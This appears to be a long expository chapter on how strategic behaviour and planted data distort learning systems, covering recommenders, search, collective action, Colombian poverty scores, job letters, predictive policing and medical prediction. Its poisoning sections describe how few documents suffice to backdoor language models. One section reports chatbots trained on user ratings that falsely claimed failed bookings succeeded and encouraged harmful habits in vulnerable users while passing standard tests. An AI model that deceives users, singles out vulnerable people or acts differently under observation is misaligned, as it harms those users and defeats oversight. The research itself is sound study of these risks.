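The Kenyan participants changed their behaviour for money, but users of a recommender may do so without payment, because what they click today affects what they see tomorrow. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, and gave participants different accounts of how its recommender learned. Those who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time.

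This is strong evidence that people take the learner into account, but it doesn't show that they misled it. A listener who enjoys a song may not bother to press the like button until she learns that it counts, and her like is then accurate information. The learner can still misinterpret it. Suppose that listeners press like on 10 songs in every 100 when they think the button hardly matters, and on 19 when they think it matters. A recommender that measures enjoyment by counting likes would estimate that enjoyment had nearly doubled, when only the listeners' beliefs about the recommender had changed.

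Laboratory participants may also press a button because they think the researchers want them to. To check this, Cen and colleagues also varied what participants stood to gain from later recommendations. They concluded from the responses that participants were not acting mainly to please the researchers.

In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants reported that they adapt their behaviour to recommenders in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked because they did not want to be shown too many of them. This misleads a learner that treats the lack of a click as a lack of interest. The survey answers are self-reported, however, and a session with an unfamiliar music player can't show how long such habits last or how much they reduce the accuracy of a commercial service.

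### Search results in a different order

A search engine can change what people click even when they aren't trying to influence it. The top result gets more clicks than the second, but this may be because it is better or because it comes first. In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt separated the two explanations with a browser extension. The extension recorded what its users clicked when they searched, and it rearranged some of the results pages, chosen at random, before they appeared. Because the choice was random, a difference in clicks between the original and altered pages had to come from the arrangement.

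From tens of thousands of clicks, the researchers found that position alone matters a great deal, since the same result drew fewer clicks when the extension moved it down the page. This directly measures performative power, a firm's ability to change people's behaviour. They used the measurement to examine the European Union's antitrust case about how Google ranked rival shopping services.

The extension tried only a few arrangements, and a search engine can also change the wording, layout and selection of results, so the experiment gives a lower bound on that power for the people who took part. But people who install a research extension may not search like everyone else. The experiment also recorded immediate clicks, not what users or websites would do if a new order became permanent. Users who kept finding worse results at the top might learn to scroll further, which would shrink the effect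 of position.

For a system that learns from clicks, the result means that its training data partly record its own past decisions. Suppose two equally good pages would each get 40 clicks in first place and 20 in second. The page the engine happens to put first will look twice as good in the data, and an engine that ranks by clicks will keep it there. Swapping the two at random on a small share of searches would reveal the mistake, with little harm to users when the pages are equally good.

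## Experiments on trained models

Björkegren and colleagues changed what Kenyan phone owners could earn and measured how the owners' data changed. Researchers can also alter training data themselves and measure how the model changes. They train models in the same way with and without the altered data, so a consistent difference must come from the alteration. A developer who notices odd behaviour in a model trained on web pages can't make this comparison, because she doesn't know which pages, if any, were planted. But since the researchers alter the data themselves, their experiments can't show how often other people do.

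### Number or share

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, mostly from the public web. Larger models usually train on more text. In earlier experiments on data poisoning, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

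Researchers tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Here, the model was meant to write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the text. To separate the effects of model size and amount of text, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

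A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked in models of every size. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise in perplexity of 50 after the phrase meant the text was visibly degraded, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 in all the models. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The effect changed little, though the share fell by a factor of about 20.

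This result weakens one defence against sabotage, limiting how much of the data any one person can supply. If the limit were a thousandth of the text, one person could still have supplied all 250 documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that planting a behaviour gets easier as models grow, because larger models train on more text, which leaves more places to plant documents, while the number needed stays about the same. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters.

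The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. When the researchers resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the number of planted examples largely determined whether it learned to switch from English to German after a cue. They also used fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, to teach a model to answer harmful requests only when a cue was present. Raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

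The planted behaviours were all simple responses to a cue. Anthropic limits the main finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours, and more complicated behaviours may need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that commercial models go through. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching behaviour, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the planted examples into the training data.

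The share of training text that is corrupted still matters for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a larger part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share, at a rate that varied with the model's size and the length of training. They did not test for planted behaviours. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to corrupt much more text than one who wants to plant a single response to a rare phrase.

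### What filtering and later training remove

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, but text on the web has to pass through several filters before it is used for training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would survive these filters if somebody posted it as reader comments. They simulated this on stored copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites.

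Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13 per cent, or one page in 750. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

The filters removed most of the planted text, but they removed nearly as large a share of pages with their original comments. The pass rates were 5.5 per cent for pages with planted text and 7.2 per cent for the originals. The filters assess the quality of whole pages, so a false comment on a good page passes with it. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of the page, and treating text as suspect if it appears between two visits to the same page. Some developers also use a program to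 rewrite web text before training. In a test, this removed unnatural strings but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

These figures come from one public set of filters, and companies may use stricter ones. Websites may also block automated comments in ways that don't show in a stored page, which would make the real share lower.

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives the increase in this rate over a model trained on clean text, in percentage points. The numbers of planted tokens are estimates based on a training length of about 40 tokens per parameter.

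| Parameters | Planted share of the text | Planted tokens | Increase after pretraining | Increase after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

After pretraining, similar amounts of planted text had similar effects, even though its share of the training data was ten times smaller for the larger model. This fits the finding about the number and share of planted texts, here for a behaviour that needs no cue. Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the remaining increase was at most 3.3 points.

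Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. The behaviour they planted survived later training on clean data and was stronger in larger models. One possible reason is that this behaviour depended on a cue that the clean data may never contain, whereas a general preference for a company can fade as the model learns to answer all kinds of questions. But the two studies also trained and tested their models differently, and neither used models larger than 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would protect a much larger model.

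### Groups that change their data by agreement

People who supply data honestly may also want to influence a model without damaging it. A single freelancer can't change how a job platform's model classifies résumés, but a few hundred acting together might. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied how large such a group has to be. The group's members agree to alter their data so that the model learns an association they want, for example between an unusual symbol in a résumé and a particular skill. The model then assigns that skill to anyone who uses the symbol.

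Let α be the group's share of the population and ξ the share of people who would have the symbol in their data anyway. Let Δ measure how much more strongly the existing data link the symbol to some other label than to the one the group wants, with a maximum of 1. If members can change both their résumés and their labels, and the model fits the data as well as possible, the share of marked résumés that get the wanted label is at least

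S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] · Δ · ξ

Suppose Δ is 1 and the group is 1 per cent of the population. If one person in 1,000 would use the symbol anyway, the group is guaranteed at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90 per cent. The guarantee falls to 1 per cent if one person in 100 would use it. The rarity of the symbol therefore matters as much as the size of the group.

The formula also suggests why the number of planted documents mattered more than their share. The factor (1 − α)ξ/α is the number of outsiders with the symbol divided by the number of members. If 250 members and 25 outsiders use the symbol, the ratio is 0.1, whether the platform has 25,000 résumés or a million. If no outsider uses it, extra résumés don't weaken the association. Similarly, ordinary text contains no evidence about what should follow a phrase that never occurs in it. However, the formula describes a classifier that fits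 its data perfectly, so it can't explain why 100 documents were too few for a language model.

A group may instead want the model to ignore a feature, such as the length of a video. Each member then reports the label that would be most likely if the feature were unknown. For a perfectly fitted model, Hardt and colleagues prove that the share of predictions that no longer depend on the feature is at least

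S(α) ≥ 1 − 2 · [(1 − α)/α] · τ

where τ is the average amount by which knowing the feature changes the probability of a label. If τ is 5 percentage points, the group needs half the population to be sure of 90 per cent. With a tenth of the population, it can be sure of only 10 per cent. Members also have to know how features and labels are related in the whole population, which they can estimate by pooling their data.

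### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the first strategy on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten computing occupations and skills each résumé showed, and used the rest for testing. In more than 2,000 training runs, they varied how many training résumés carried a rare formatting symbol, then added the symbol to every test résumé and counted how often the model gave the target label.

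When the group changed both text and labels, it succeeded consistently with less than 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Changing labels is a demanding condition, since a platform may assign them itself.

If members could change only their text, the symbol helped only in résumés that already had the target label. To get the model to add that label to its list, the group needed about a tenth of these résumés, or about 1 per cent of the whole dataset for database administrators, 2 per cent for web developers and 5 per cent for software developers. Even then, the model did not reliably rank the label first. When the researchers replaced some of the other labels with random ones, the group could also control the top label. This agrees with the theory, in which a group has to outweigh any evidence in the data for a different answer.

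Training the model for longer made it easier for the group to influence. A developer who trains a model longer to reduce ordinary errors may therefore also make it easier for a small group to influence.

The researchers made the changes themselves, without any freelancers. The experiment shows what a group could achieve if every member followed the plan and the platform did nothing in response. A platform that deleted unusual symbols before training would probably have removed this one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention research that applies the same idea to practical goals, such as getting lesser-known musicians more exposure on streaming services and raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

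Real groups also have to persuade people to join. Suppose full success is worth 1 to a member, taking part reduces a member's benefit by 0.2, and outsiders get half the benefit without doing anything. If the group's success is S, a person gains by joining only when S − 0.2 is more than S/2, which means S is above 0.4. Everyone has a reason to join once the group passes that point, but until then it can't grow unless somebody pays people to take part or they join for other reasons. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson. According to *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), later studies confirmed that free-riding is a problem for such groups and found that success also depends on the platform's learning algorithm.

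### Several groups at once

The résumé experiment had only one group, but a platform's users may belong to several groups with different aims. If 100 people use a symbol to get one label and 150 use the same symbol to get another, a classifier that fits the data perfectly learns to associate the symbol with the second label, and the first group does not get the label it wanted.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested pairs of groups on a text classifier and a recommender. In some cases, a group almost always succeeded alone but succeeded only about 25 per cent of the time when another group was active. The groups could also help each other unintentionally. Results from testing a single group may therefore poorly predict what it would achieve on a platform where other groups are also active.

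Theoretical work has begun to cover such cases. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) relates the success of several groups to their sizes and to how well their aims agree. A group that can't see what the others are doing can make only limited use of this result. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on success that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies.

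Recruiting more members doesn't always help either, since Zhu and colleagues found that people in a larger group are not always better off.

### Models trained on simulated ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on paid people to compare answers, but a developer can also train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are free and reflect what users like, which is not always what is good for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on the consequences. The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from users simulated by another language model. They trained the chatbot after each round of conversations, then began another round.

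In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot told them about it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about a harmful habit and rewarded the chatbot for approving of it. The chatbot had already had safety training and gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of further training it was encouraging the habit.

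Few real users would reward such answers, so the researchers also tried populations in which most simulated users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded approval of their harmful habits, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and still advised the others properly. It could distinguish them because the conversations began with a description of the user, and the easily influenced ones appeared gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when other traits distinguished the two groups. Treating the groups differently earned the highest ratings because no single way of answering could please both.

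This makes the behaviour hard to find. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would include, on average, only one user from the 2 per cent. The chatbot trained with this population scored the same on standard tests for flattery and offensive language as it had before training. More generally, a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being trained, in which case its behaviour in training would not reliably predict its behaviour in use.

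Two remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, though it did improve scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped making false claims about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

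Williams and colleagues got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular model. But they chose which answers the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what training can do if some users rate this way, without showing how many real users do. They considered a trial with real people too costly and ethically difficult. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. Wen's study supports the concern about deception, but not the finding that a model singles out vulnerable people.

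The experiment also provides little evidence for the theory of changeable goals' prediction that such training leads a chatbot to change what people want. The users with harmful habits wanted approval from the start, so the chatbot only had to recognise them. In a third setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and the trained chatbot made them much more likely to do it. But these users gave higher ratings because the simulation assumed they would enjoy the experience, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic.

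## Records of gaming in systems in use

Outside an experiment, an investigator has to work out from a system's records alone whether anyone altered the data and who did.

### Colombia's poverty score

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities sent interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods for the Census of the Poor, or SISBEN. The interviewers asked about housing, utilities, schooling, work and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Most programmes that used the score accepted urban families who scored 47 or below. Until 2002 the main benefit was subsidised health insurance. Later benefits also included housing improvements, food for the elderly and education subsidies.

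Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, traced how manipulation of this score changed over time. Their March 2010 draft uses records of about 18 million urban residents. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipalities decided when to hold interviews and processed the answers. In the early years, many people thought having an interview was enough to qualify. The number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most visibly before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since interviews held before an election can be honest. Mayors couldn't serve two terms in a row, but they could still help their party or their own later career.

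Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Anyone who had the formula could see that a small change in a family's recorded answers could move it across the threshold. In the points table that Camacho and Conover reproduce in their web appendix, a cement floor adds 3.7 points and a dirt floor adds none. Recording a dirt floor instead of a cement one would therefore lower a family's score from 50 to 46.3.

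From 1998 on, the number of people fell abruptly just above a score of 47. Camacho and Conover measured this drop as a share of each year's interviews, in percentage points. From 1994 to 1997 it was never more than 0.08 points and could have been chance. It was 0.87 points in 1998, 1.68 in 2001 and 1.55 in 2003. These are large drops, because any one score accounts for only a few per cent of people.

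The position and timing of the break are the main evidence of gaming. If Colombians had simply become poorer, scores would have fallen everywhere, without a cliff at the one number that decided eligibility. Camacho and Conover also checked several innocent explanations:

- The formula might produce more scores just below 47 than just above it. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there.
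- The recession of 1999 might have changed the distribution. They applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained by looking poor, and the scores ran smoothly through 47.
- Municipalities might have become better at finding the poor. But the balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, and the municipalities that held interviews later were not poorer.

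Officials as well as households altered the signal. In one municipality, the records show interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers to others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent scored below the cutoff, compared with half of the people in the 1993 household survey. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. In four municipalities, however, somebody entered whole-number scores that the formula can't produce.

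There is less evidence of gaming by households. There were stories of families hiding their possessions and lending one another children for the interview, but these acts leave much less of a trace than an official copying one set of answers 45,000 times.

The link with elections suggests that politicians lowered scores to win votes. Where the previous mayoral race had been closer by about 18 percentage points, the break at 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before the next election. Camacho and Conover found no significant link in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier, when votes mattered less. The evidence for this motive is still much weaker than the evidence for the break itself. The main estimate rests on only 132 observations, and given the margins of error, its difference from the estimate of 0.07 for a year earlier could be chance.

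Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of roughly 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Nor can anyone tell from the records how many of the three million were in real need but had been scored too high by a crude formula.

The manipulation can mislead researchers too. They often measure the effect of health insurance by comparing people just below a cutoff with people just above it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. After 1998, the group just below 47 included families whose scores somebody had lowered, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the insurance.

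### Hiding the formula and checking the answers

A second census began in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. The government also restricted interviews and new benefits before elections in certain municipalities. Gaming continued despite the secrecy, as households could easily guess that owning a washing machine wouldn't help them qualify for benefits. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals in the second census.

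The fourth version, designed in 2016, added a prediction of each person's income. According to *Experimenting with poverty* (Lopez, 2020), a critical report for the Colombian digital-rights group Fundación Karisma, the planning department made the change because the share of people scoring below 50 had grown while poverty, as measured in sample surveys, had fallen. Gaming would produce this pattern, but so could a difference in what the score and the surveys measured. A rising share of low scores is also much weaker evidence of gaming than a sudden drop in the distribution of scores at a cutoff.

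The department also planned to check people's answers against at least 34 other databases, including records of pensions, taxes, property and debts. These checks make it harder to get away with a false answer, even for someone who knows the formula. In an early comparison with health and pension records, the department flagged 653,000 cases in which people seemed to have high incomes or to be dead. This figure isn't a count of cheats, since a dead person may be on the register only because nobody updated it. Lopez objects that the government presented its own poor record-keeping as a victory over dishonest claimants. The other databases can also be wrong. Under a 2018 agreement, the credit-data company Experian gave the department access to its estimates of people's incomes but accepted no liability for their quality.

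When Fundación Karisma asked how the new score worked, the department refused to explain because people might then falsify their information. Lopez objects that people whose health care and income depend on the score can't understand it or challenge a mistake. Her report documents the rules and plans but doesn't measure whether false answers became rarer, so it doesn't show whether the benefits of secrecy justified these harms.

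### Job applications after language models

A job application is a strategic signal, and employers have always expected it to be flattering. It can still be informative if a good one takes effort, as the economist Michael Spence argued about education in 1973. Suppose half of the applicants for a job are able, and being taken for an able worker is worth €10 to every applicant. Tailoring a letter to the job costs an able applicant €4 in time and effort, because he quickly sees what the job involves, and costs anyone else €15. Only able applicants then write such letters, so an employer who receives one can be sure that the writer is able. If a program writes the letter for ten cents, everyone sends one, and the employer again has only a 50 per cent chance of picking an able applicant, even though nobody has lied and the letters may be better than before.

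Differences in how easily people can send the signal help the employer here, unlike in the loan example, because the people who can send it more easily are the ones the employer wants. The signal fails when everyone can send it equally easily.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small programming jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model graded a large sample of the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had understood the task. Proposals that were nearly copies of the same worker's other proposals received no points for tailoring. On a small set of proposals, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other. The website also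 recorded how long most applicants took to apply after opening the job post.

The table compares applications from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with later ones. Except for the number of applicants, the later figures cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average applicants per job | 29 | 63 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
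| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each point of letter score | 1.7 points | None |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent more time on an application wrote better-tailored letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took only a minute and a half, so a program could save little effort. In April 2023 the website introduced its own tool that writes a letter with one click. Letters written with it averaged 11.9 points, and those that took more time tended to score lower.

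The evidence that language models improved the letters is strong. When Galdin and Silbert followed the same workers over time, average scores were steady until the tool appeared and then rose sharply. The evidence about how well the letters predicted good work comes from comparing two periods, between which the number of applicants per job doubled and language models may have changed the programming work itself. The five-star ratings also exist only for people who were hired. Still, a general change in the market would not obviously explain why the letters stopped predicting good work while time spent on the application continued to predict it.

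The figures most often quoted from this study come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then simulated the same market without informative letters. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tend to ask for more money, so they are hired less when employers have little but price to go by. Average wages fall by 5 per cent, and employers end up about as well off because they pay less for weaker workers. But the simulation removes the signal completely, whereas employers in the real market still gave better letters some weight in 2024.

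Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the arrival of the writing tool on the same website more directly. They compared how letters changed for workers with and without access to the tool, which was available only with certain paid memberships. They measured tailoring by the overlap in wording between letter and job post. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and use raised it by 1.31. Workers who had written the most generic letters improved most, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.

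Across 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing, the link between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent. It weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so tailoring a letter by hand became less useful too. The link between replies and a worker's reputation on the website grew 22 per cent stronger, which probably makes it harder for newcomers to find work. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool came out, so other programs may have caused some of this change.

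Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages. This only partly conflicts with the simulation, in which total hiring barely falls and the main change is in who gets the jobs, which totals don't measure. Wages do fall in the simulation, but the data end five months after the tool's launch, when the letters still had some value.

### Text planted for chatbots

A false web page can affect a chatbot's answer if the developer trained the model on it, or if the chatbot finds it in a web search while answering and uses it as a source. Text planted for training has to pass the developer's filters and can't take effect until the next model, whereas text planted for retrieval can work as soon as a search engine lists it and stops working when the search engine drops it. Controlled experiments show that a few hundred planted documents can teach a model a simple behaviour,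 but they don't show that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot.

The most discussed case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US disinformation research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers, the group suggested that they might be intended for AI systems.

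NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request that a propagandist might make. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of the 450 answers, and 56 answers, or 12 per cent, linked to the network's pages. A link is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved the page, but an answer that repeats a claim without a link is harder to trace, because the network mostly copies material also available elsewhere.

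Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. They attribute these references to data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that a search returns mainly poor sources. The two audits are fairly close on how often chatbots cite the network but differ much more on how often they repeat its claims. The choice of claims and questions could explain a good part of this difference, since two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malicious.

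A later audit supports the point about wording. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine for *Talking Points* (October 2025). About 18 per cent of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, and the rate was higher for questions that invited a pro-Russian answer than for neutral ones. This figure covers Russian state media in general, so it doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence.

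Data voids explain why a search returns the network's pages, but someone may still have planted those pages, since subjects that no one else covers are a good choice for influencing chatbots. The publishers' intentions can only be inferred from the volume of text and the lack of readers, and influence through training remains unproven. An audit could separate retrieval from training by asking every question with web search on and off. If a false claim disappears when search is off, the chatbot was probably retrieving it. If the claim remains, the model probably learned it in training, though perhaps from one of the outlets that the network copies.

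## Records of outcomes changed by predictions

Colombian officials rewrote survey answers, and freelancers sent letters that a program had written for them. A system's records can also become misleading when nobody misreports anything, because its predictions affect what people then do and record. Measuring this effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without the predictions, and each of the usual ways to get one has a weakness.

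### Patrols and recorded crime

Police discover some offences only because an officer is nearby. If software sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, the patrols discover more crime there, and the software then sends them back. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this loop with one officer and two districts. Each day the officer picks a district with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, and adds any incident he discovers to the record.

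Suppose district A has 60 past records and district B has 40, but crime is equally common in both, so the officer finds an incident on one day in ten in either. Over 100 days, he spends about 60 in A and 40 in B, and adds six records for A and four for B. A still has three records for every two in B, and nobody could tell from the records that crime is equally common in both. Like the forecast of bank failures, this model is stable but bad.

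Now suppose he finds an incident on 10 per cent of days in A and 11 per cent in B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52.4 per cent of their time in B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the very long run, B gets all of them. If each district starts with 100 records and there is a single officer, B's share would typically take more than 350 years to reach 60 per cent. The loop runs much faster if the districts differ more, if there are more officers or if the software discards old records.

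Residents also report crimes, and these reports don't depend on where the patrols went. The table shows the long-run share of patrols that the formulas give for district B and for the busier of two areas of Oakland, California. Ensign and colleagues estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents a day in the busier area and 2.82 in the other.

| Records that the software uses | District B | Busier Oakland area |
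|---|---|---|
| Share in proportion to crime | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| Officers' discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Discoveries and residents' reports, equally weighted | 53.6% | 59.9% |
| Discoveries only, with a correction | 52.4% | 56.7% |

The correction discards a larger share of the incidents discovered in places that officers visit often. If officers go to A on nine days in ten, the software keeps one in ten of the incidents they discover in A and nine in ten of those they discover in B. The reassuring result in the third row rests on the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate in every district, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

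Kristian Lum and William Isaac had demonstrated the loop in 2016 with PredPol, a program used by police in Los Angeles and other American cities. PredPol models crimes like earthquakes, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. Ensign and colleagues recount that when Lum and Isaac ran it on Oakland's drug-crime records and simulated the extra incidents that patrols would discover, the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. When Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol 300 times, its predictions swung widely and did not settle at the right ratio, but with the correction they fluctuated around it.

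Lum and Isaac used public health data to estimate where drug users live, and treated this as a stand-in for where drug crime occurs. The two could differ, because people may carry or use drugs far from home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human-rights research group behind the study, replies that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the program would make even representative data unrepresentative. This is a good defence of the claim that a feedback loop exists, but any claim about how far patrol locations differ from the locations of actual drug use still depends on the estimate.

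Both studies start from real police records and simulate everything that follows. Evaluations of real deployments have mostly examined other topics, such as crime levels and racial bias in arrests. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, a study co-written by PredPol's founders found a small reduction in property crime, while RAND found no decline with a similar tool in Shreveport, Louisiana. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated a Chicago pilot that listed people at high risk of gun violence and referred them to local commanders. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used a randomised trial to study racial bias in arrests (*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*).

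Such evaluations can show whether crime or arrests changed, but not whether the records drifted from actual crime. A police force could test for drift by sending a small share of patrols to randomly chosen districts and comparing what they find with the program's predictions.

### Treatment that hides or confirms a prediction

A medical prediction can change what happens to the patient, whereas a police patrol may change only the record of crime. If a warning about a complication leads doctors to treat the patient in time, the complication doesn't occur and the warning looks like a false alarm. If a poor outlook leads them to withhold a treatment that would have worked, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct.

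van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit.

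Doctors often judge such models by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table applies the AUC to invented figures for the radiotherapy case and for a warning that leads to useful treatment, with 100 patients in each group.

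| | Radiotherapy withdrawn | Warning acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Survival for six months | A complication |
| Group whose treatment changes | Fast-growing tumours | High risk |
| Cases of the outcome in that group, before and after | 40, then 20 | 40, then 15 |
| Cases in the other group | 60 | 10 |
| AUC before deployment | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC after deployment | 0.71 | 0.56 |

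Using the first model deprives 20 patients of their six months, yet the model appears to become more accurate. Using the second prevents 25 complications, but its predictions end up little better than chance. A hospital that monitors only the AUC would therefore keep the first model and discard the second.

Checking the predicted probabilities as well as the ranking only partly helps. Both models predicted 40 cases in the group whose treatment changed, and both are now wrong, one because patients did worse and the other because they did better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model with correct probabilities before deployment keeps them afterwards only if treatment stays the same or changes only where it has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, but that conclusion holds only if the predicted outcome is all that matters. If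 radiotherapy had no effect on survival for the patients who stopped receiving it, their survival would still match the prediction and they would have avoided the side effects.

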